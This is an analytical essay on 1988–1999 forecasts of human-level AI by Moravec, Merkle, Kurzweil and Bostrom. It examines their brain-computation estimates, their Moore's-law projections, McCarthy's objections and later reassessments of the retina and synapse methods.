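# Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI from 1988 to 1999 and how they fared

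## The forecasts, their authors and the steps they share

Between 1988 and 1999, four writers estimated how much computing a human brain does: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom then projected the falling price of computing to find when a machine of that speed would become affordable. They used the resulting year as a guide to when human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do, might arrive. They showed their arithmetic, so anyone can check each step, and many of the years they named have now passed.

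### The works

The earliest work is Moravec's book *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). According to the Social Science Research Council's description, Moravec expected machines to match humans within forty years, in perceiving and acting as well as in reasoning. He thought a robot would need at least ten trillion calculations a second.

Merkle wrote two short articles for the newsletter *Foresight Update*. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) estimated the brain's storage capacity and arrived at a very small figure. He suggested that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if someone knew how to organise it. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) used the brain's power consumption to bound its computing speed. He thought that hardware would "soon" overtake the brain but gave no year,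 so he supplied a brain estimate rather than a full forecast.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil considered what programs could and couldn't do, without calculating computing speed, to predict when computers would pass the Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil's chapter *Passing the Turing Test* divides success into four levels. He placed the top level, where no reasonable person familiar with the field doubts that computers can pass, between 2020 and 2070. He emphasized the hardware argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to the publisher's summary of the 2000 paperback, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, with human-level capabilities "not far behind".

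Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, forecast the arrival of superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He made a case that it would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, but his hardware calculation is about matching one human brain. He wrote the paper in 1997 and added postscripts until 2008.

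Moravec meanwhile recalculated his own numbers, briefly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and at length in his book *Robot* (1999). An online preview of the book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, opens with the premise of the whole approach: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

These authors read each other's work. Merkle checked one of his calculations against *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for his help. Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec, and his e-mail *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) publicised the journal issue that carried Moravec's paper. Agreement between their numbers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

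### Units

The forecasts mostly give speed in operations per second, or ops. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. MIPS stands for million instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command that a processor carries out. One MIPS is therefore 10^6 ops, and 100 million MIPS is 10^14 ops. FLOP/s, the usual unit today, counts only arithmetic on decimal numbers, and a megaflop is a million of those operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a trillion (10^12) is two orders of magnitude below 10^14.

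Converting between these units is imprecise, even for a single machine. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that could only play chess. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess and about a thousand MIPS for anything else.

Computing power is even harder to measure in brains, since neurons don't execute instructions. Merkle thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited a brain. He proposed counting signals at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, or adding up the distance that all nerve impulses travel in a second. For the retina he counted additions of continuous quantities instead. He remarked that one such addition seems to accomplish more than one synapse signal, so it is unsurprising that counting additions gives a smaller number for the same brain. A later essay, *Energetics of the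 brain and AI*, concedes that such figures compare unlike quantities and treats them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. A threefold difference between two brain estimates therefore means very little, while a thousandfold difference probably reflects some real disagreement about the brain, though part of it may come from counting different things.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have since used "Moore's law" for several claims, and Bostrom pointed out two ambiguities in the term. The doubling time could be one year, two years or whatever the latest data show. It is also unclear what doubles, since Moore described how many transistors fit in a given area, not how fast the chip runs. Density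 and speed had risen together up to then, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that this would continue. He proposed keeping the name for a broader claim, that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar grows exponentially.

Kurzweil distinguished Moore's law from the exponential growth of computing in general. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described Moore's law as a statement about shrinking components on chips, and said that four earlier technologies had already brought exponential growth to computing. According to a review of his 1999 book in The New York Review of Books, he expected silicon chips to reach their limit in about 2020 and another technology to take over at once. He based this on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which the reviewer noted was Kurzweil's own invention.

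The forecasts depend on the broader claim because buyers pay for speed, not transistor density. The doubling time matters a great deal. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives about a thousandfold gain, every 18 months about a hundredfold, and every two years only 32-fold.

### The common calculation

With a brain estimate and a doubling time in hand, the date follows from one line:

**date = starting year + doubling time × log2(brain estimate ÷ speed available at the start for the chosen budget)**

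The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm (log2) of the target speed divided by the current machine's speed. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. A brain estimate of 10^14 ops is 67 times that speed, or about six doublings away. Reaching it would take six years if speed doubles every 12 months and nine years if it doubles every 18.

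The logarithm makes the answer surprisingly insensitive to errors about the brain. A tenfold mistake in the brain estimate is 3.3 doublings, and Bostrom himself remarked that raising his upper estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. The budget works the same way: spending a thousand times as much saves about ten doublings. Errors in the doubling time are worse, because it multiplies everything else. Moravec put the computers available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. From there to 100 million MIPS is between 17 and 18 doublings, which takes about 18 years at one doubling a year and 35 years at one every two years. (The formula also simplifies Moravec's reasoning somewhat. He worked from a chart of computing per dollar on which the doubling time had itself shrunk from two years to one.)

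These steps produce a date for human-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer as fast as the brain is estimated to be, whether or not anyone can make it think. Forecasting human-level AI from that date takes further assumptions, as the forecasters knew.

The forecasts depend on someone paying for the machine and devoting it to AI. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he chose a budget of $1,000. Bostrom based his forecast on a supercomputer and allowed up to ten extra years for AI researchers to get access to one.

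Human-level AI also requires software. Merkle called this "a major challenge" and said no more about it. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast, and that the controversy was over whether the software would exist. Bostrom proposed copying the way the brain learns.

Moravec also proposed an order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He pictured human skills as a landscape with a flood rising over it, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This order doesn't determine the final date, but it lets people test the forecast along the way by checking which skills machines have acquired so far.

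### Moravec's forecasts of the 1970s

Moravec had been making such calculations for more than a decade before *Mind Children*. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he traced the idea to his computer vision work in the early 1970s, when he found that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, was far too slow to process images from two cameras in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers then had about 1 MIPS, a million times less, and his colleagues considered the estimate "horribly pessimistic".

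But he was optimistic about closing the gap. In 1974 he drew up a chart on which the price of a transistor fell a hundredfold per decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, and he reckoned that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could connect a million of them within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Researchers would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew. By the end of the decade he could see that no such project was coming, so he switched to a forecast of about 20 years, provided AI received the kind of effort that went into the nuclear weapons laboratories.

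His papers from the time are more varied than this recollection suggests. The case first appears in Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and a revised version, Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), derives the factor of a million in two ways:

- **From vision.** He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each over a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for just one, which makes it 1.6 million times too slow. He then knocked off about a factor of ten, since a program needn't apply every operation to every part of the picture.
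- **From switching.** He took 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and compared the resulting 40 trillion bits a second with roughly 10 million for the PDP-10. He called the ratio "about a million", though it is closer to four million.

He also expected a boom in cheap processors to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. At that rate, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1988.

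Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) contains a slower forecast that fits the formula. He estimated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers, at $10 million each, would match a brain, for a total of $100 billion. If costs kept falling tenfold every five years, which is a doubling of computing per dollar every 18 months, the same power would cost $10 million after twenty years. For the mind itself he argued separately, by analogy with evolution. It had taken roughly equal spans to get from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates and from those to humans. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

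The ten-year forecast failed badly. By Moravec's later figures, supercomputers in 1990 did a billion calculations a second, a thousandth of what he had said was necessary. The twenty-year hardware forecast held up well. In 1998, machines costing tens of millions of dollars did a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 ops, close to what he had projected for that money. But by then he had raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, to 10^14 ops.

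### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI research, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He liked to joke about what developing that theory would require, which Moravec remembered as two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

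McCarthy's written reply to the 1976 essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is more careful than the joke. He denied that speed was sufficient, because existing ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also doubted that more speed was necessary, since he thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. Yet he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

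McCarthy based his sharpest objection on Moravec's own arithmetic. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were only impractical on current machines. McCarthy answered that, if so, a slow computer should be able to run one slowly. By Moravec's figures, fully processing a single picture would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should be able to demonstrate the solution.

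This seems right but incomplete. Nobody had a program for human-level vision that only needed a faster machine. But the 1978 version of the essay contains what amounts to an answer. Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle by camera, and each frame took several minutes to process. He often needed tens of frames to see whether a change had helped, so one trial took hours, and any idea that needed ten or a hundred times more computing would have taken days or weeks to try. On this account, slow hardware holds back research before a working program exists, by limiting how many ideas a researcher can test. This is compatible with both McCarthy's complaint about missing ideas and his concession about the shortest path.

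Neither man changed his position much afterwards. Moravec had accused the field's leaders of "scientific snobbery" for wanting to find the laws of intelligence before building anything, and asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had worked that way. In the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' peer commentary (1998) on his paper, he wrote that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most of human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous computing power. In *ripples and puddles* (2000), he conceded that the claim that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

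McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He did not demonstrate this, and it is hard to see how he could have without the missing program. In a set of lecture slides, he denied that AI had its own Moore's law. He also denied that making computers another 1,000 times faster or neural networks bigger would be enough. He put the wait for human-level AI at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." If he was right that progress depends on fundamental new ideas, the formula can predict when a computer of a given power will be available, but not when human-level AI will arrive.

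## Estimating the brain from the retina

In the 1970s Moravec compared neurons with electronic switches, so he had to guess how much useful computing a neuron's switching amounts to. By the mid-1980s he was preparing *Mind Children* and wanted a more careful calculation. He recalled in 2004 that he started again from the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job he could describe, and worked out how much computing a robot would need to do that job. He then scaled the answer up to the whole brain. This retina method gave him 10^13 ops in 1988 and 10^14 ops ten years later.

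### From edge detectors to 100 million MIPS

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes the image before it reaches the brain. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image, layers of other cells combine their signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) put the number of neurons in the retina at about 100 million, of five kinds. He took each ganglion cell to signal a difference in brightness within one small patch of the image, either across the patch (an edge) or over time (motion).

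Programs for robot vision detect edges and motion too, so Moravec knew roughly what each detection costs a computer. The calculation in the 1998 paper by Moravec has three steps:

- **One image:** 1 million detections × 100 instructions each = 100 million instructions.
- **One second of vision:** 100 million instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions, so the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS.
- **The whole brain:** 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

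Moravec based the 100 instructions on his own experience with vision programs. According to Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, *Mind Children* based the ten images a second on the speed at which people stop seeing separate frames. Moravec acknowledged in the book that people can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 instead of ten would make the estimate five times larger, a small difference by the standards of this subject.

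The factor of 100,000 is much less well supported. Moravec gave the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres and described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That makes the retina smaller than 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain more than 30,000 times as large, which is consistent with a ratio of 100,000 but doesn't establish it.

### Matching function and simulating neurons

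Dividing 10^14 operations per second among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, since a real one can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He was instead describing very efficient programs that reproduce the collective behavior of about a thousand neurons without representing them individually. Each such program would have a million instructions per second.

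The retina shows how this saves computing. It has 100 million neurons and a million outputs, so about 100 neurons contribute to each output on average. A vision program calculates the same output in 100 instructions, ten times a second. That is 1,000 instructions a second for the group, or ten per neuron. Ten instructions a second is far too few to simulate a nerve cell, but it is enough for edge detection, which only requires comparing the brightness of nearby points in an image.

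Estimates based on simulating neurons are much higher. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for one second. According to the Open Philanthropy report, running it for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith thought this was probably more detail than the brain's abilities require. To show how counting parts can mislead, he used the V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10^14.

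This reduction in computation is possible only for someone who knows what the tissue computes. Moravec had a reasonable idea of this for the retina, but nobody had one for most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and thought. Bostrom expected that researchers who could simulate idealised neurons and wire them together correctly would also learn to replace thousand-neuron modules with something that needed less computation. But he added that if they could build the modules only after building a whole brain, this optimisation would arrive after human-equivalent AI and so couldn't help to produce it. Moravec's 10^14 is therefore easier to defend as an estimate of what a mature, efficient program needs than of what the first working program needs.

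### Why the figure rose from 10^13 to 10^14

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article Moravec adapted from *Mind Children*, explains the 1988 figure. He used the same retina calculation as in 1998, with a million results produced ten times a second and at least 100 instructions needed for each, but scaled it up to the brain differently. He wrote that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He picked "a compromise factor of 10,000", which is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and got 10^13 ops. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeated this result.

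In 1998 he dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone. His figure for the retina hadn't changed, so the whole tenfold increase came from his new choice of how to extrapolate, not from any new measurement of the brain.

In 2004 Moravec recalled that he had first scaled by neuron count and later switched to volume, which doesn't quite match the 1989 article. Dividing 100 billion neurons by 100 million gives a factor of 1,000, which would have produced an estimate of 10^12 ops instead of the 10^13 he published. The 1989 article is more reliable because it was written soon after the book and its arithmetic works.

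Bostrom also described the method as estimating the computing power per neuron in the known region, then multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain. Applied literally to Moravec's retina figures, this gives ten ops per neuron and 10^12 ops for the brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 already did 1.5 × 10^12, so by this estimate human-equivalent hardware existed when Bostrom was writing. He instead used Moravec's published figure of 10^14, apparently without noticing that it was based on volume rather than neuron count.

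In his 1989 article, Merkle scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. He assumed that computing each ganglion cell's output takes about 100 additions of continuous quantities and that the retina repeats them 100 times a second, a figure he credited to a private communication from the vision researcher Tom Binford. For a million ganglion cells, this comes to 10^10 additions a second. His sources put the number of nerve cells in the brain at 10^10 to 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times the retina's 10^8, so he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 additions a second for the brain.

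Merkle thought this agreed well with Moravec's figure, which was then 10^13. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences between their estimates cancel. Merkle assumed that the retina repeats its calculations ten times as often as Moravec assumed, but with 10^11 neurons, the middle of his range, he would have scaled up by a factor of only 1,000, where Moravec used 10,000.

Besides neurons and volume, the Open Philanthropy report considers synapses and energy use. It also includes a much larger estimate of the retina's size by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. The following table applies these ratios to Moravec's 10^9 ops for the retina.

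| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Brain estimate (ops) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume, with Sarpeshkar's larger retina | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Compromise of 1988 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Volume, as in 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Scaling from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count makes Moravec's estimate a hundred times larger. Computing power must double between six and seven more times to make up the difference, which delays the forecast by about seven years if it doubles every 12 months, or ten years if it doubles every 18 months.

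Estimates of the retina's size also vary. Sarpeshkar put the retina at 0.4 cubic centimetres, or about 0.4 grams. In a 2008 passage that Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes, Moravec put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that weight, which he rounded up to get 100 million MIPS again. The two retina weights differ by a factor of 20, which is more than the gap between Moravec's 1988 and 1998 estimates. Some of the difference may be because Moravec counted only the circuitry.

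### The Deep Blue check

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of that figure, and considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, Kasparov was using the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, and one would expect a close match with Deep Blue.

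The trouble is that Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. The check amounts to one equation with two unknowns:

**brain estimate × efficiency at chess = 3 million MIPS**

Any sufficiently large estimate of the brain's computing power can be made consistent with Kasparov's chess by choosing a suitable efficiency. The 1988 figure of 10^13 ops would require him to be 30 per cent efficient, and Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 would require an efficiency of about 1/30,000. Neither is obviously absurd, since human brains didn't evolve to play chess.

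Moravec's other comparisons make it harder still to say what a reasonable efficiency would be. In the 1998 paper he put human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which for a brain of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14. The retina counts as fully efficient at detecting edges, because he defined the conversion that way. Chess could fall almost anywhere between these extremes. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec remarked that hardly anyone other than Kasparov could reach 1/30. If so, people with brains of much the same size have very different efficiencies at chess, and the choice of 1/30 for the champion needs some justification beyond making the numbers agree.

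The match might still provide a minimum. If Deep Blue used its computing as well as any chess program could, Kasparov's brain should be worth at least 3 × 10^12 ops, because efficiency can't exceed 100 per cent. That would count against the 10^12 that comes from scaling by neurons. But if a better program could play as well on a tenth of the computing, the minimum would fall to 3 × 10^11, and even the lowest figure in the table would be above it. So the Deep Blue check gives very little support to 10^14 in particular.

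### The objections of 1998

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published a discussion of it. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter and said he was better at coming up with ideas than at defending them. Other commentators objected to the brain estimate itself.

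Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and unusually regular in structure. It also has to be flat to work, which puts its cells further apart than in a solid block. The cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network, which Sandberg thought could have significantly more computing power.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because the two tissues have different structures and work under different constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. He assumed that the brain has between 10^11 and 10^12 neurons, calculated that this was 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina has, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But Moravec had multiplied by 100,000, so Sandberg's ratios would lower the estimate, to between 10^12 and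 10^13 ops. His case for a higher number therefore depends on the structure of the cortex and on a separate calculation from signals between groups of cortical neurons, which gave 10^16.

Moravec conceded that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. But he defended scaling by volume. Two small neurons require the same materials and metabolism as one neuron twice as large, so he expected evolution to maximise computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. A large neuron with thousands of synapses might do the work of many small ones. He was also unimpressed by counts of neural signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

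Some evidence supports Moravec's side. The Open Philanthropy report cites about a billion synapses for the retina, or around ten per neuron, whereas the brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron. If synapses account for much of the computing, an average brain neuron should contribute far more than a retinal one. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons in about 10 per cent of its volume. Scaling by neuron count would therefore also assign it about four-fifths of the brain's computing, but some people born without a cerebellum reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence. Other researchers dispute some of these cases.

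But the argument that evolution economises on metabolism can also support a lower estimate than Moravec's. If it does economise, energy use should be at least as good a yardstick as volume, and the brain uses only about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina. That would lower the estimate to 4 × 10^12. The Foresight Institute post also suggests that scaling by volume may give too high a figure, because much of the brain consists of bundles of connections, which take up space without doing the kind of processing that the retina does. The post describes Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and guesses that human-level thought needs between 10^13 and 10^14 ops.

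Moravec couldn't say whether his estimate was too high or too low. Because vision matters so much to survival and the retina must be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary nerve tissue, which would make the estimate for the brain too high. But evolution had more freedom in tissue that doesn't have to let light through and may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

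Bostrom leaned towards the first possibility because of redundancy, the use of many neurons to do what fewer could do if they were more reliable. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He saw no reason to expect more redundancy in the retina than in the cortex, and some reason to expect less, since evolution and individual learning have probably optimised low-level tasks like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. If he was right, a program that matched the cortex's function could save even more computation than one that matched the retina's. This conflicts with Sandberg's view that the cortex is computationally richer than the retina, and neither man had a measurement to settle the question.

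Paul Hughes raised a different objection in the same peer commentary. Neurons contain microtubules, protein filaments that form part of the cell's internal skeleton. Hughes thought these might take part in computation, and that Moravec was wrong to treat a neuron as a simple on/off switch. If microtubules did matter, he wrote, Moravec would have to raise his figures by at least a factor of 100.

Moravec answered that his comparison started from what the whole retina does, not from neurons, so it already included the contribution of every mechanism inside the cells, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". This is a good reply to Hughes, and it shows the method's main attraction, which is that a forecaster can be wrong about how neurons work and still get the right answer. The method does assume that the same mechanisms contribute about as much in the rest of the brain. Włodzisław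 Duch, another commentator, rejected the premise because he saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. He also pointed out that they occur in all cells with a nucleus, which makes it hard to explain why minds should depend on brains in particular.

### Later models of the retina

The exception in Moravec's reply to Hughes turned out to matter, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. According to the Open Philanthropy report, neuroscientists have found that it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash failed to appear, adjust to enormous changes in light level, and help suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many of these functions were known when Moravec made his estimate, but the estimate doesn't include them.

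Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the signals that ganglion cells send in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith used two of these networks to redo the first half of Moravec's calculation:

- **Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019)** trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' real responses, where the cells' own reliability was 0.8. It needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, or 10^13 for a retina with a million of them.
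- **Batty and colleagues (2017)** trained a two-layer network on primate cells and captured around 80 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. It needs roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the retina.

Moravec had estimated 1,000 operations a second per cell, so these figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times higher than his. By the second figure, a single retina would need as much computing as he had estimated for the entire brain. Scaling up by the various ratios between retina and brain gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the first network and 10^17 to 10^20 from the second. With Moravec's original figure included, estimates from the retina method now range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

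These results don't show that Moravec was wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more, because the networks predict the electrical pulses of individual cells, which is a different and probably harder task than finding edges and motion in an image. They also show only that a certain amount of computing is nearly enough for that task, and a more efficient program might need much less. The computing needed per cell also depends heavily on how many cells share one network. The salamander network needs about 2 billion FLOP/s per cell in a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, and Carlsmith reached 10^7 only by assuming that 2,500 cells could share it.

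A complete model of the retina might need more computation than either network, because both worked on small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes and neither adapts to changing light. One expert whom Carlsmith consulted, however, didn't expect adaptation to add much. Artificial retinas don't show how much computation is needed either. Existing implants work poorly, but the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Open Philanthropy that this is because it is difficult to connect a device to the right fibres of the optic nerve, not because of limits on computation.

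Moravec's 10^9 ops is therefore best understood as an estimate of the compute needed to perform two of the retina's functions efficiently. Whether that is also enough to match what the retina contributes to human sight depends on how much the brain relies on its other functions and on the exact timing of the pulses.

Starting from the visual cortex would avoid some of these problems, because it is more like the rest of the brain than the retina is. It can also be compared with computer programs, which now match people at recognising objects in difficult images. But the visual cortex does more than recognise objects, and its full function is much less clear than the retina's. Carlsmith gave both versions of the method less weight than estimates from the brain's neurons and synapses, which he put at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He took the visual cortex comparisons as weak evidence that this range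 isn't much too low, and the neural-network models of the retina as even weaker evidence for a higher figure.

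## Estimating the brain from synapses, energy and memory

Moravec estimated what one piece of nervous tissue accomplishes and scaled it up, while the other forecasters mostly counted signals. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called impulses or spikes, along a fibre called the axon, which branches and ends at synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. If each arrival counts as one operation, the brain's speed is the number of synapses multiplied by the number of spikes that reach each one per second. This synapse-counting method doesn't require knowing what any given part of the brain does. It gave the forecasters 10^16 to 10^17 ops, a hundred to a thousand times Moravec's figure.

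### Four counts

In his 1989 article, Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second, citing a neuroscience textbook. Bostrom started from 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each and assumed that each synapse carries an average of 100 signals a second, with 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he stated as 10^17.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that each neuron has an average of 1,000 connections, or 100 trillion in all, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes the passage.

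In the peer commentary that Hanson opened, Sandberg counted groups of neurons. He assumed that the cortex has 30 billion cells, organised into columns of about 100 cells that each represent one "state" or unit of thought. He estimated that there are about 10^8 columns and assumed that each connects to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links.

| | Connections | Signals per second | Counted per signal | Total |
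|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 synapses | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg | 10^14 links between columns | 100 | 1 instruction | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 synapses | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |

Three of the totals are within a factor of two of each other, but this does little to confirm them. Merkle used ten times as many connections as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the signalling rate, and these differences mostly cancelled.

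Some of the inputs are plainly guesses. Bostrom assumed "say, 5 bits" per signal and then counted each bit as an operation. If he had counted one operation per signal, his total would have been 5 × 10^16. Sandberg's total depends heavily on rounding. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, which he rounded to 10^8. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the unrounded figure would have given nine times as many links and a total of 9 × 10^16.

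### How often neurons fire

The signalling rates now look much too high. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 signals a second and seems to be the source of his figure of 200. Connections may actually signal far less often than that.

According to Carlsmith, neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show averages between 0.01 and 10. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent", meaning that they rarely fire.

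Energy use also suggests that firing rates are low. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average only 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 if he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. If Lennie was right, Merkle's figure of 10 and Bostrom's of 100 are both far too high.

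Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second. He thought 10 was possible, but only if Lennie was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Putting 0.1 to 1 into the older calculations gives 10^14 to 10^15 ops for Merkle, 10^13 to 10^14 for Kurzweil and 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 for Bostrom.

Bostrom had attributed the thousandfold gap between his figure and Moravec's to redundancy in the brain. His count assumed there was none, so he treated the count as an upper bound. With the lower firing rates, his count is only 2.5 to 25 times Moravec's 10^14, so most of the gap may have arisen because his firing rate was too high.

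Sandberg's count may be easier to defend. He didn't say whether his rate describes a whole column, but it is reasonable if it does, because a column of 100 neurons that each fire once a second sends out 100 spikes a second.

How much computing each spike requires remains uncertain. Bostrom's figure implied updating each neuron every 10 milliseconds. He acknowledged that the exact timing of inputs can decide whether a neuron fires, and that updating every millisecond would multiply his estimate by ten. He kept the lower figure because the other numbers in his estimate already seemed too high. A year later, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, Bostrom (1999) raised a more serious difficulty, that much of the brain's computing might happen in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. If dendrites multiply signals as well as add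 them, counting synapses could underestimate the brain's computing. This fits poorly with his claim in the 1998 paper that the true value couldn't be much higher than 10^17.

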